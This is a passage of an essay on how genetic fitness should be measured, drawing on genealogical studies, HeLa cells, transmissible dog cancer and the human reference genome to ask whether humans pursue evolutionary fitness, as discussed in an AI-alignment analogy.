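Some invented numbers can be used to estimate when a person should switch from having children to preventing human extinction. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out before the chosen date, and a person could lower this by one in a million with the effort it takes to raise a child. Someone with two children should have a third, which would raise the line's chance of survival by about 11 percentage points. Someone with 62 children should work on preventing extinction instead, because another child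 would add slightly less than one in a million. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but under any similar assumptions, a man who has already donated sperm to dozens of families would do more for his line by helping to prevent a nuclear war than by donating again.

### Ancestors who pass on no DNA

A surviving line soon mixes with others. The count of a person's ancestors doubles with each generation back and soon exceeds the number of people who were alive. Joseph Chang (1999) modelled a population of constant size n in which each child's parents are picked at random. In this model, everybody's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂ n generations ago, which is 20 generations for a population of a million. About 1.77 times as far back, or 35 generations, everyone who has living descendants is an ancestor of the entire population. This is true of about 80% of that generation.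 The other 20% have no living descendants, and that share is the extinction probability from the branching process with a mean of 2.

People don't pick partners at random from the whole world, so Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang (2004) simulated a world with continents, towns and limited migration. In one of their more cautious simulations, the most recent common ancestor of all living humans lived about 3,400 years ago, and everyone alive about 7,400 years ago was an ancestor of either all living humans or none. These dates depend on guesses about how often outsiders reached isolated places, because a single group with no outside contact would make both dates much earlier.

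If the future resembles these models, two people alive today whose lines both survive the next ten thousand years will have exactly the same set of descendants. This makes Thoday's decision to assign fitness to groups look sensible. A person's choices can affect whether they are among the 80%, but if they are, their line survives for as long as humanity does.

A person can also be somebody's ancestor without having passed on any DNA to them. When the body makes an egg or sperm cell, paired chromosomes swap sections, so each chromosome in the cell is a patchwork of pieces from two of the future child's grandparents. The number of pieces increases with each generation further back, but the number of ancestors grows much faster.

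For an ancestor ten generations back on the mother's side, the sum goes as follows:

- A child receives 22 chromosomes from its mother, leaving aside the sex chromosome.
- Each earlier generation cuts them in about 33 more places, so nine more generations give about 22 + 9 × 33 = 319 pieces.
- The pieces come from 2^9 = 512 ancestors, or about 0.62 pieces each.
- If the pieces fall at random, the chance that a given ancestor supplied none of them is e^(−0.62), or about 54%.

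So a given descendant has, more likely than not, inherited none of this DNA from a given ancestor ten generations back. For an ancestor fifteen generations back, the chance of inheriting none rises to about 97%. Other descendants may still carry some of the ancestor's DNA, and if there are thousands of them, at least one very probably does.

In *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023) used genealogies from two Swiss parishes, Linthal and Elm, to study 3,475 people born between 1575 and 1735. They calculated what share of the parishes' gene pools in 1990 each person could expect to have supplied, assuming that every parent passes on half of their genes to each child. For 73% of them, the share was zero. Some of these people probably have descendants elsewhere, since the study counts a line as lost if its members move away, and emigration accounted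 for a median of 40% of the descendants who did not continue a line locally. People whose lines survived supplied an average of 0.1% of the gene pool. One man in Linthal supplied 0.6%, which is six times the average when fitness is measured by gene copies, though he did no better than the other people with surviving lines when it is measured by lineage survival.

### Genghis Khan's descendants

Tatiana Zerjal and colleagues reported in *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* (2003) that about 8% of men across a large part of Asia, from the Pacific to the Caspian Sea, had closely similar Y chromosomes. These men made up about one in 200 men worldwide. Small differences between the chromosomes pointed to a common ancestor in Mongolia about a thousand years ago. The team proposed that Genghis Khan and his male relatives, who ruled much of the region and had many children, had spread this Y chromosome.

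Later work has weakened the connection with Genghis Khan. Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues (2018) sequenced more of the chromosome and estimated that the group was about 2,600 years old. They concluded that it came from ordinary Mongols. Nobody has found Genghis Khan's grave, so his DNA can't be compared with the group's.

Whoever the founder was, the spread of his Y chromosome is weak evidence of how widely his other genes spread. A father passes his Y chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, but he passes on only half of his other DNA, in pieces. A man with the founder's Y chromosome descends from him through an unbroken line of fathers. If the founder lived 27 generations ago, roughly when Genghis Khan did, that is one of 134 million lines going back that far in the man's family tree. The calculation used for ten generations gives a chance of less than 1 in 70,000 that any of the founder's DNA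 from the other 22 pairs of chromosomes came down this line. The man may well descend from the founder through other lines too, but his Y chromosome is not evidence of that.

The 8% is the founder's share of only one chromosome, the Y, though newspapers often treat it as his share of Asia's genes. A maximiser of gene copies would care about the other chromosomes too. The male line is just as poor a guide to lineage survival, because a man with five daughters and no sons can have many descendants without passing on his Y chromosome.

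### Do small families pay in the long run?

Someone with one or two children might reply that a small family helps their lineage survive. Parents with fewer children can give each one more education and property, and well-placed children may eventually have more descendants. The idea has a sound basis in biology. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world, because a parent with too many offspring can't look after them. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have explained modern small families this way. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, much of the early work was theoretical because few records covered enough generations to test the idea.

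Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, used such records to study 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, together with their parents and all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. They scored each person by adding up the expected number of future children of every living descendant, weighted by the descendant's relatedness to that person.

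Small families did help children succeed. Children from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and earned more. The advantage was still detectable among the parents' great-grandchildren, and for university entrance it was largest in families that were already well off.

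Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. Long-run scores rose roughly in a straight line with the number of children, across the whole range, in richer and poorer families alike. If small families had a long-run advantage, people with a middling number of children should have had the highest scores. A person's long-run score had a correlation of 0.84 with their number of children and 0.97 with their number of grandchildren. People in the sample had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have given the highest score.

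Small families are unlikely to produce a benefit in later generations, because the advantage in the Swedish data had nearly disappeared by the third generation. The parents' social position accounted for an additional 11.2% of the variation in their children's education but only 1.6% of the variation in their great-grandchildren's, and the figures for family size fell from 2.0% to 0.3%.

A better objection is that family size wasn't randomly assigned. People who had eight children may have been healthier or fonder of children than people who had two, and may have passed this on. The study therefore can't show exactly how many descendants a given couple would have gained by having another child. But the hypothesis was that large families harm their own prospects, and the study found no sign of that.

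These scores measure something close to gene copies. The data from Skellefteå are more direct evidence about lineage survival, and they support the same conclusion. Kolk and Skirbekk found that lines were most likely to die out if the first generation had few children. People in the highest-status and lowest-status occupations both had an increased risk of leaving no descendants, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that status protects a line. In the Swiss parishes, Young and colleagues found that children from larger families each made slightly larger genetic contributions, whereas a trade-off would have made those contributions smaller.

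Some evidence from poorer times points the other way. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, report a trade-off between the number of a woman's offspring and how well they did in turn, using three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Their records end before healthcare and economic reforms improved living standards in Finland. An extra child plausibly endangers its siblings when food is short, and that danger plausibly disappears where nearly every child survives.

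The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation of small modern families fits both sets of results. He suggests that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children because these used to bring more surviving descendants, and that parents with two well-educated children are still seeking them. In a modern economy, a family can keep investing in education almost without limit, and people do so even though it no longer gives them more grandchildren.

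Gambling on a small, rich family makes little sense if the goal is lineage survival, because a huge number of descendants counts no more than a few. Some people still see such a family as a good gamble, since a few dynasties have kept their fortunes for centuries and an only child might found another. This might appeal to someone who wanted a small chance of a huge number of descendants.

### Will high fertility be inherited?

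Several participants in the alignment debate think the gap between what people want and how much they reproduce is temporary. They argue that contraception is new, and that people who want children now have more of them than people who only want sex. If the wish for children is partly genetic, they expect it to spread until most people have it.

The argument depends on how *heritable* fertility is, meaning how much of its variation in a population goes with genetic differences. A rough calculation shows that modest heritability could be enough for fertility to recover. Suppose that adults have 1.7 children on average, with a variance of 2. Because large families contribute more children, the average child comes from a family of about 2.9 children, 1.2 more than the average adult has. The standard formula for selection multiplies this difference by the heritability. If the heritability is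 0.1, average family size rises by about 0.12 in a generation, and if it is 0.3, by about 0.35. Fertility would then return to the stable level of 2.1 in two to four generations.

Family size runs in families. Lynch and Lynch (2017), in *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland*, used a genealogy covering more than two centuries and found that full siblings resembled each other in how much they reproduced, in every decade of birth. Kolk and Hällsten (2017), in *Demographic and Educational Success of Lineages in Northern Sweden*, likewise describe reproductive success as inherited, both before and after industrialisation. But siblings share a home and often a religion as well as genes, so their resemblance doesn't show how much of it is genetic.

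*Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* reports that the age at which women had their first child explained 15.9% of the variation in their contribution to population growth over 108 years, and that inherited genetic differences in this age explained 6.1%. The genetic figure rose to 17.3% when the researchers included some women they had first left out because of unusually long gaps between births. Because the estimate depends so heavily on which women are included, it is a weak basis for a forecast.

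In Uppsala, family size showed little sign of being inherited. People from families with seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families with one or two, and Goodman and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from zero.

Changes in how people live have also had much larger effects on fertility than selection could have had in the same time. The Uppsala parents had 3.2 children on average, and those of their children who became parents had 2.3. This drop of 0.9 in one generation is more than twice the rise that selection would produce with a heritability of 0.3. The calculation of that rise assumes that the same genes keep favouring large families, but different genes may do so when contraception is unreliable than when everyone can choose. So selection will probably raise fertility if conditions stay stable for long enough, but they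 have kept changing for the past two centuries.

Even if the forecast is correct, it concerns future people and doesn't show that people today are pursuing fitness. One supporter of the argument concedes that only a small minority of people now plan their lives around having offspring.

Selection also might not produce people who care about fitness. Any inherited trait that leads to more children would spread, including a love of babies, a tendency to start a family young or carelessness with contraception. Someone who loves babies may have six and never consider donating eggs. And a maximiser of lineage survival who already had dozens of children would put most of their effort into preventing human extinction, which selection can hardly favour. A person who prevents a nuclear war saves everyone's children equally, so any genes that inclined them to do it would not become more common relative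 to other genes.

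## The spread of DNA as molecules, cells and information

Unlike gene copies and lineage survival, the spread of DNA does not depend on people being born, because it includes a person's DNA wherever it is.

Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated in 2016 that about three trillion of an adult's cells have a nucleus, which is where nearly all the DNA is. Each nucleus holds about 6.5 trillionths of a gram, so an adult contains roughly 20 grams. Each child who grows up adds half that, about 10 grams, to a parent's score, so a parent of two has 40 grams to a childless adult's 20. If people could add DNA only by having children, this score would rank them much as a count of children would, but there are far quicker ways to make DNA.

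### Molecules and sequences

Philosophers distinguish *types* from *tokens*. The word "letter" contains six tokens, which are the marks on the page, but only four types: l, e, t and r. A DNA molecule is a token, while the order of its bases (the chemical units written as A, C, G and T) is a type that any number of molecules can share.

A person's fitness cannot be the survival of particular DNA molecules. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands separate and the cell builds a new partner for each. After 30 rounds of copying there are about a billion molecules, and only two of their two billion strands come from the original. Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), therefore used "gene" for all the replicas of a stretch of DNA throughout the world. Counting genes in this sense means counting the individual copies (tokens) that belong to the same type.

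In *Natural Selection* (1992), the evolutionary biologist George Williams argued that a gene is the information a DNA molecule carries, and that the molecule is only the medium. He later compared genes to *Don Quixote*, which is the same book on paper, on a disc or read aloud. If he is right, it is hard to see why only copies made of DNA should count. A computer file with the same sequence would also be a copy of the gene.

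The spread of DNA can mean the number of DNA molecules with a person's sequence (the *molecular reading*) or the number of copies of that sequence in any medium (the *information reading*).

### Copying DNA in a test tube

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a routine laboratory method for copying a chosen fragment of DNA. A technician mixes the DNA with a supply of bases, a copying enzyme and *primers*, which are short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the fragment. Heating the mixture to about 95°C separates the strands. When it cools, the primers stick to their matching sites, and the enzyme builds a new strand from each one. A cycle takes a few minutes and at best doubles the number of copies, so a single fragment becomes, after 30 cycles,

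2^30 = 1,073,741,824

Real reactions produce fewer copies, because some fragments aren't copied in each cycle and the reaction slows as the ingredients run out. If each cycle copied only 90% of the fragments, the total would be about 230 million.

A technician would normally start with thousands of copies instead of one. Starting from 6,000 copies, about a hundredth of the number in a drop of blood, 30 ideal cycles would make more than six trillion. The donor's whole body contains as many copies of the fragment, counting two in each nucleus. If the fragment is 1,000 bases long, the new copies weigh about seven millionths of a gram. An afternoon's work with a few small tubes could therefore produce as many copies of the fragment as raising two children.

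Someone who wanted to maximise DNA molecules would probably copy the whole genome, and the easiest way is to grow cells. Industrial cultures can reach about 10 million cells per millilitre, so a 10,000-litre vat would hold 100 trillion cells, with as much DNA as 33 adults. Since a child carries only half of a parent's DNA, it would take 66 grown children to match one vat. Two vats would therefore hold more of a person's DNA than the 100 children of the sperm donor, who had by far the highest inclusive fitness of the people scored earlier. The vats' owner could also extract the DNA, dry it, store it somewhere cold and start again, because the cells don't need to be alive if only the molecules count.

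Almost nobody would call this person the fittest human who ever lived. Biologists use fitness to explain why some traits become more common than others, and building the vats does not make any trait more common. If an allele made people want to build vats, it would be no more common in the next generation than if its carriers had spent the money on boats.

One participant in the alignment debate asks whether genetic fitness has to involve genomes at all, or whether it could include patterns written in binary, and argues that the history of selection fits either reading. That is true because, for nearly all of human history, people could make many more copies of their DNA only by having children or helping relatives have them, so counting molecules and counting children gave much the same ranking. But history can't be used to choose between any two measures that agreed in the past, even if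 one of them is absurd. The choice has to depend on what the measure is supposed to explain.

### Copies that can reproduce

The obvious fix is to count a copy only if it can build an organism that reproduces. This rules out PCR fragments and dried DNA. It also rules out most cells in a vat, since ordinary human cells stop dividing after about 50 doublings, though some cells can divide indefinitely.

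HeLa cells come from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Baltimore woman who died in 1951. Doctors took a sample a few months before her death, without asking her, and its cells became the first human cells to grow indefinitely in a laboratory. Lacks had five children. The growth of the cells has not led to any more children or grandchildren, so it adds nothing to her inclusive fitness or to the survival of her line.

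It is hard to find out how many HeLa cells there have been. In *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, Skloot reports one scientist's estimate that all the HeLa cells ever grown would weigh over 50 million tonnes, and another's that they would stretch more than 350 million feet if laid end to end. These can't both be right. A HeLa cell is about 20 micrometres across and weighs around three billionths of a gram, so a line of that length would contain about five trillion cells and weigh about 16 kilograms. The first estimate is about three billion times larger.

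The 50 million tonnes is what HeLa could produce, though people often quote it as the amount that laboratories have grown. According to Skloot's notes, the cell biologist Leonard Hayflick had calculated what HeLa would yield after 50 doublings if somebody saved all the cells, which he called impractical. Reaching 50 million tonnes would also require starting with about 15 million cells, roughly a flaskful, because 50 doublings of a single cell would make only about three tonnes.

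The US National Institutes of Health's *Impact of HeLa Cells on Biomedical Research* counts over 110,000 publications between 1953 and 2018 that cite the use of HeLa cells, which allows a rough estimate of the real amount. If the work behind each publication used a billion cells, the total would be 110 trillion cells, weighing about 330 kilograms. The billion is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it is right, laboratories have grown as many HeLa cells as there are cells with nuclei in 37 adults. The HeLa cells would hold more DNA than those adults, because most of them have extra chromosomes.

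In 1991 Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa cells were a new microbial species, which they named *Helacyton gartleri*. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *HeLa Cell Line* reports that the second half of the name honours Stanley Gartler, the geneticist who revealed in 1968 that many supposedly separate cell lines were really HeLa. According to Discover's *No Longer Human*, Van Valen argued that the cells don't mate with humans, live in a completely different environment and evolve separately. Mutations that help a cell grow in a dish become more common, and laboratories in different places now have different strains. Richard Strathmann, a marine biologist, independently argued that many cancers have made the same change from a many-celled animal to a single-celled organism.

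Some biologists objected that survival in a dish is artificial. Van Valen replied that modern maize can't survive without people either, and nobody doubts that maize is an organism. This is a good reply, although the new name hasn't caught on and he edited the journal that published it. HeLa can pass the test without being a species, because it only has to consist of organisms that reproduce, and it seems to.

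The other cell line, canine transmissible venereal tumour, doesn't depend on laboratories. It is a cancer that dogs catch when they mate. Living cancer cells move from one dog to another and grow in the new host, so every tumour descends from the cells of one dog that died thousands of years ago. *Transmissible Dog Cancer Genome Reveals the Origin and History of an Ancient Cell Lineage* (2014) suggested that this dog may have lived about 11,000 years ago. *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2019) later compared tumours from 546 dogs and put the origin between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago, most likely in Asia or Europe.

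The tumour is now found in dogs worldwide. The founder's closest known relatives, the dogs that lived in the Americas before Europeans arrived, have almost completely disappeared. So the founder's DNA has spread much further through the cancer than its relatives' DNA has through their offspring.

Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*, found that one branch of the tumour, known only from Nepal and India, contains about 15 million bases, or 0.6% of a dog's genome, from a dog other than the one in which the cancer began. They think the cancer cells may have swallowed pieces of a dying cell some 2,000 years ago. If DNA counts towards fitness whenever it is in something that reproduces, catching the cancer has been increasing this second dog's fitness ever since.

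So both cell lines pass the repaired test, and a maximiser could pass it by turning its own cells into an immortal line and growing them in vats. But the test looks different when applied to each allele instead of the whole genome.

The 2014 study of the dog tumour found 1.9 million mutations. More than 10,000 genes carried changes that alter the proteins they code for, and 646 genes had been lost. A tumour doesn't need eyes or legs, so it can lose the genes for them without harm. Genes for basic tasks such as cell division must still matter, but Baez-Ortega and colleagues found only weak or distant signs of selection and concluded that the tumour changes mainly by chance. Most of the founder's alleles are still multiplying only because they are in the same cells as the few that keep the cancer growing.

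One can therefore also require that a copy's sequence affect how often it gets copied. This excludes most but not all of the dog's alleles, and probably most of Lacks's.

Researchers who study the tumour treat its fitness as separate from the dog's. By the tumour's fitness, they mean the ability of its cells to keep growing and infecting dogs. Baez-Ortega and colleagues suggest that this fitness may be declining despite the tumour's worldwide success, because a lineage that reproduces without sex has trouble getting rid of harmful mutations. The tumour can therefore have an enormous number of copies while its fitness declines, and neither the number of copies nor the tumour's fitness measures how well the founder did as a dog.

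### A genome on a disk

Under the information reading, sequences stored on computers would also count. A person's full genome has about 6.2 billion base pairs. Each can be recorded in two bits, so the file takes up about 1.5 gigabytes.

One man would do unusually well by this standard. Geneticists compare new DNA samples with a standard sequence called the human reference genome. About 70% of the version they have used for most of this century comes from an anonymous volunteer who answered a newspaper advertisement in Buffalo, New York, in 1997. Research computers all over the world hold copies of his sequence.

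The number of copies of his genome file doesn't depend on what his genes do. The project needed a good sample from somebody, and another volunteer's alleles would have spread just as widely. His file does have two of the properties that matter in evolution. It descends from his DNA, and if someone introduced an error, later copies would contain it. But the sequence has no effect on its own success. An allele for short sight and an allele for good sight get copied equally often, because they are in the same file.

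A file's inability to build an organism is not enough to rule it out as a copy of a genome, because DNA can't build one without a cell either. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome of about a million base pairs from a sequence on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome. Nobody has done this with a human genome, which is some 3,000 times as long, but the experiment supports Williams's view that the same gene can pass from DNA to another medium and back. The resulting bacteria surely carry copies of the original genome. It is less clear that the file was already a copy worth counting, since it might never have been used.

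Files are also hard to count. Many storage systems keep only one copy of duplicate files and record where the others should be. If a thousand people save the same genome on such a system, it could be counted as one copy or a thousand. A short program could print the sequence a trillion times, and it is unclear whether those trillion copies exist before the program runs. DNA molecules don't raise this problem, because each one takes up its own space.

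A maximiser who counted copies in every medium would still do best by filling vats with cells, and would make little use of disks, because cells store genomes far more compactly. Storing as many separate, full copies of a genome as one adult body contains would take about 4.5 billion one-terabyte drives. Even if ten million computers hold the Buffalo volunteer's sequence, a teaspoon of his blood contains more copies.

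### What each reading requires

Four conditions have come up so far:

- *Causal descent*: the copy comes from the person's own DNA, through some chain of copying.
- *Heredity*: it passes on its sequence, including any changes, to later copies.
- *Reproduction*: it is part of something that makes more of its own kind.
- *Effect on its own success*: its sequence makes a difference to how many later copies there are.

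Even the loosest reading of genetic fitness should count only DNA that is causally descended from the individual's own. Human DNA varies so little that, without this condition, a stranger's vat of DNA would add almost as much to someone's fitness as their own vat would. Short sequences also match by chance, and those matches shouldn't count. If bases came in random order, any particular run of 12 would occur nearly a thousand times in a genome the size of an onion's.

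Descent matters less when we score an allele instead of a person. Most cases of achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, come from a new mutation at the same position in the same gene. Selection affects new and inherited copies alike. But a man with achondroplasia didn't cause the same mutation in a stranger, so the stranger's copy can't add to his score.

| What counts as a copy | Descent | Heredity | Reproduction | Effect on own success | Best plan for a maximiser |
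|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA molecules | Yes | No | No | No | Fill vats and store the DNA |
| The sequence in any medium | Yes | No | No | No | The same, perhaps with some disks |
| DNA in organisms that reproduce | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Grow an immortal cell line |
| DNA that also affects its own success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, but only some alleles count |
| Alleles in the human gene pool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Add children to the population |

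The four conditions don't imply a restriction to the human gene pool. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues put a virus's RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the molecules had lost 83% of their length, because shorter ones could be copied faster. There were no organisms in the tube, but the molecules passed on their changes, and their sequences affected their success.

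The restriction makes sense if the question is whether people pursue fitness. People have the drives they have because alleles for those drives replaced other alleles in the human population. HeLa cells crowd out other cell cultures, but they don't replace alleles in that population. If an allele made people more likely to develop a tumour like Lacks's, the success of HeLa would not make the allele more common among humans, and the cancer would make it rarer.

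The restriction doesn't have to involve mating. Some species of whiptail lizard in North America are entirely female, and their eggs develop without sperm. The daughters still compete with other lizards for food and space, and an allele that helps them survive becomes more common in the next generation. Biologists count those daughters as offspring, even though they are almost exact genetic copies of their mothers.

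## What a counterfactual fitness maximiser knows, wants and can do

Biologists already use an imaginary fitness maximiser. According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, most biologists who study the design of organisms imagine that an animal acts to maximise its inclusive fitness. This imaginary animal can choose only among habits that its species could have evolved.

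Judging whether humans are misaligned with evolution requires a comparison with a *counterfactual fitness maximiser*, an imagined person in a real person's position who chooses every action to raise a stated fitness measure. The imagined person lives today and has access to sperm banks. If the measure is inclusive fitness, the real person's shortfall is the difference between their inclusive fitness and the maximiser's. The size of that shortfall depends heavily on how the two differ apart from their goals.

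### Changing the goal, the skill or the whole person

This example follows a 25-year-old man who has an ordinary job and will eventually have two children. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the comparison changes.

| What is different about him | Children |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| His goal | 8 |
| His goal, and he learns whatever a curious person could find out | 60 |
| The same, with exceptional skill at planning | 300 |
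| Everything, including his body | No obvious limit |

If he had a new goal but no new ideas about how to reach it, he might marry someone who also wanted a large family. But anyone who cared only about fitness would soon look up how to increase it, so 60 is a fairer comparison than 8. The gap between 2 and 60 is evidence about what the real man wants, whereas the gap between 60 and 300 shows only that he isn't exceptionally good at planning.

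The age at which someone becomes a fitness maximiser matters too. A woman who starts to care only about fitness at 20 could have many children of her own, while one who starts at 50 would mostly have to help her relatives have children. Early adulthood is a sensible starting point, because children have little control over their lives and many opportunities have gone by middle age.

### Soares's two offers

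Soares tries to find out what people want by imagining offers they could accept or refuse. One concerns your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art, which led your ancestors to do useful things such as settling in safe places with plenty of food. The offer would replace that enjoyment with a mechanism that does the same job by calculation, over a longer time horizon. It would also give you enough extra attractiveness to make up for any effect that losing interest in art had on potential partners. Soares would refuse, and he thinks a real fitness maximiser would accept.

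Soares's other offer is to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to promote your genes' fitness as effectively as possible. A fitness maximiser should consider this almost the best offer anyone could make, but Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent. He would eagerly accept if the entity instead pursued what he would want on reflection, so he doesn't object to replacement as such.

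These offers test only what a person wants. Nobody really has the opportunity to exchange their body for a fitness-maximising machine, so we can't use the machine's enormous score to measure how much fitness anyone has passed up.

Shoshannah Tekofsky, who believed at the time that some people do maximise fitness, replied in an essay she has since retitled *Deprecated*. She argues that people refuse the offer about beauty because they distrust brain surgery, and because enjoying beautiful things helps them cope with stress, which is good for fitness. She suggests less frightening versions of the offer. In one, a pill makes healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting. In another, a genie has found you the perfect partner, who will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. Tekofsky expects most single people would want to meet this partner.

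She may be right about that, but people could accept these offers for reasons unrelated to their genes. A commenter who was trying to lose weight said he would take the food pill because it would save willpower and give him a longer and more pleasant life, and he hadn't thought about having more children. Similarly, most people want a perfect partner whether or not they want children. An offer shows whether people want fitness only if it increases their fitness without giving them anything else they want. The offer of replacement meets this condition, and Tekofsky turned it down.

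One reader of Soares's essay objected that you can't discover what a mind optimises by asking what it would do in imaginary situations. Someone who says they would trade all beauty for more descendants will seem odd, which hurts their chances of having descendants, so a secret fitness maximiser would also say it would refuse the trade. Another reader suggested that people could examine their feelings in private. The objector replied that people are imperfect liars, so a maximiser might do best by deceiving itself too.

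This weakens the offers as evidence. But if a maximiser would refuse both in public and in private, no answer to such a question could count against the idea that people are maximisers. People's actions are better evidence than their answers, because concern for reputation can't explain why a man passes up a way of having children that his friends would never hear about.

### Would a small change be enough?

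Soares concedes that there may be no small change to human psychology that would greatly increase fitness, since natural selection would already have favoured it. This seems to help his opponents. If there is no such change, the maximiser would differ from a human by more than one adjustment, and it is less obvious that a real person could have acted like a maximiser.

The concession applies mainly to the conditions in which people evolved. Selection has had hardly any time to favour a liking for sperm banks, so such a liking could be a small change that greatly raises fitness today.

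A small psychological change can also be difficult to produce genetically. Genes affect how a brain grows and what it finds rewarding, and people then form their desires over years of learning. There may be no mutation that strengthens the wish for descendants without changing anything else. In that case, the change could have failed to evolve even if it would have been useful for thousands of years.

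One participant in the debate tests this by considering the desire for many surviving grandchildren, which any ancestor could have understood. He likes the thought of a couple of grandchildren, but a hundred seems worse to him than two, partly because he values calm. His desire to read books affects his daily life more than any thought of descendants does. He claims that he would have higher fitness if his only motive were to have as many grandchildren as possible, and that this would probably have been true even in ancestral conditions.

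He offers several guesses about why people didn't evolve that way. Working out which friendships would lead to more grandchildren may have taken more thought than it was worth, or people may not have been clever enough to plan that far ahead. Selection also had to modify existing brains, and perhaps no available genetic change would have produced the right desire. Nobody in the exchange has evidence that favours one guess over the others. All of them try to explain why people lack the goal, so they leave open whether a person who had it would benefit from it today.

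### What the maximiser knows

Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, so they can hardly pursue it. Cannell makes a related point in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, where he describes an ancient Sumerian who lived to ensure the success of his children and kin. A commenter remarked that this goal was not exactly inclusive fitness, though about as close as one could reasonably hope for. Cannell replied that the concept didn't exist until 1964. He thinks it ridiculous to require people to have the technical definition in mind.

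He is right that a maximiser doesn't need the word. Someone who counted surviving grandchildren would make most of the same choices as someone who had read Hamilton. The grandchild counter might adopt a baby, though, while the Hamilton reader would do so only if it helped their own relatives, and would also give some weight to nieces and cousins. Both would see the point of donating sperm, which requires knowing only where babies come from and that clinics exist. Ignorance of genetics therefore explains very little of a modern man's shortfall.

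False beliefs are a bigger difficulty. Suppose a couple stop at two children because they believe a small, well-educated family will have more descendants in the long run. The Swedish records suggest they are wrong. If the imagined maximiser shares their belief, it will also stop at two, and the couple will show no shortfall compared with it. If it knows the truth, it will have more children, and the couple will appear not to care about fitness when they have only made a mistake.

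The best solution is to give the maximiser the couple's beliefs at the start and let it learn whatever they could have learned. Someone whose whole purpose depended on family size would presumably check whether having a small family increases fitness. A couple who never check, and who don't change their plans when somebody shows them evidence that it doesn't, probably had other reasons for stopping at two.

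The maximiser shouldn't know anything that nobody could have found out at the time, such as which of its children will die young. If it did, humans who did worse than the maximiser only through bad luck would seem to lack interest in fitness.

### One maximiser among people who aren't

A hypothetical stable population of 500 men and 500 women has 1,000 children, two per person on average. If one man becomes a fitness maximiser and fathers 100 of the children, while the number of births stays the same, he supplies 5% of the next generation's genes instead of 0.1%. The other men's average falls from 2 children to 1.8.

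Any of the other 499 men could have done the same, but for all 500 to have 100 children each, the women would have to give birth 50,000 times. With 1,000 births, the men will average two children each however hard they try. The total number of gene copies can grow. If every woman had six children instead of two, there would be three times as many copies, but each person's share of the gene pool would still average 0.1%, because the shares always add up to 100%.

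Each man in the population may have been able to greatly increase his relative share, even if they could not all have done so together. Humanity's shortfall therefore can't be the sum of individual shortfalls.

Biologists build the lone deviator into their mathematics. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, the effect of an action on inclusive fitness is what happens when the actor, and only the actor, departs from the population average. One example concerns animals that live in groups with a fixed number of breeding places. Each young animal either competes for a place at home or leaves to compete in another group. Let z be the fraction that leave and μ the fraction of leavers that die on the way. For every animal born, 1 − μz are left to compete, so an animal that reaches the competition has a fitness of 1/(1 − μz). Averaged over all the young, including the ones that die,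 fitness is

(1 − z)/(1 − μz) + z(1 − μ)/(1 − μz) = 1

This is true for every value of z, so the population can't raise its average by leaving more often or less often.

A single animal can still gain by leaving when it would otherwise have stayed. It loses μ/(1 − μz) through the risk of dying, but gains r(1 − z)/(1 − μz)² by making room for the relatives who stay. If half the young leave (z = 0.5), a fifth of those die (μ = 0.2) and relatedness within the group is one half (r = 0.5), the loss is 0.22 and the gain 0.31, so the animal does better by leaving. If all the young left, average fitness would still be 1.

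The animal's relatives may have inherited the same unusual tendency to leave. The calculation leaves this out because the animal doesn't control what its relatives do. A human maximiser should likewise choose its actions without assuming that its brothers have become maximisers too.

If everyone were a maximiser, many of the opportunities open to a lone maximiser would also disappear. An infertile husband who cared only about his own genes would not agree to raise a donor's child. Single women would still need donors, but every man would want to be one, so men might have to pay to donate.

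Other people's reactions need more care than their goals. Clinics will turn away a man with a hundred children and partners will leave him, so it would be unfair to assume that everybody treats him as they would a father of two. People's dispositions to react should stay the same. One defender of the view that humans pursue fitness suspects that civilisation is an agreement between would-be maximisers to avoid the more aggressive methods, since anyone who used them would face retaliation. If retaliation would leave a person with fewer descendants, the maximiser will avoid those methods too.

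Laws should stay the same as well, though a maximiser need not obey them. A commenter on *Deprecated* imagines a man who donates sperm under a dozen false identities and breaks into laboratories to replace other men's samples with his own. It is no surprise that most people fall short of this very demanding standard, since they care about honesty and fear prison. They fall short of a law-abiding maximiser by less, but that shortfall is harder to dismiss.

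The maximiser should also start with the real person's money, though it may earn more and would spend very little on anything that didn't raise its fitness. A rich person's shortfall will therefore often be larger than that of a poor person with the same number of children.

### What "could have" means

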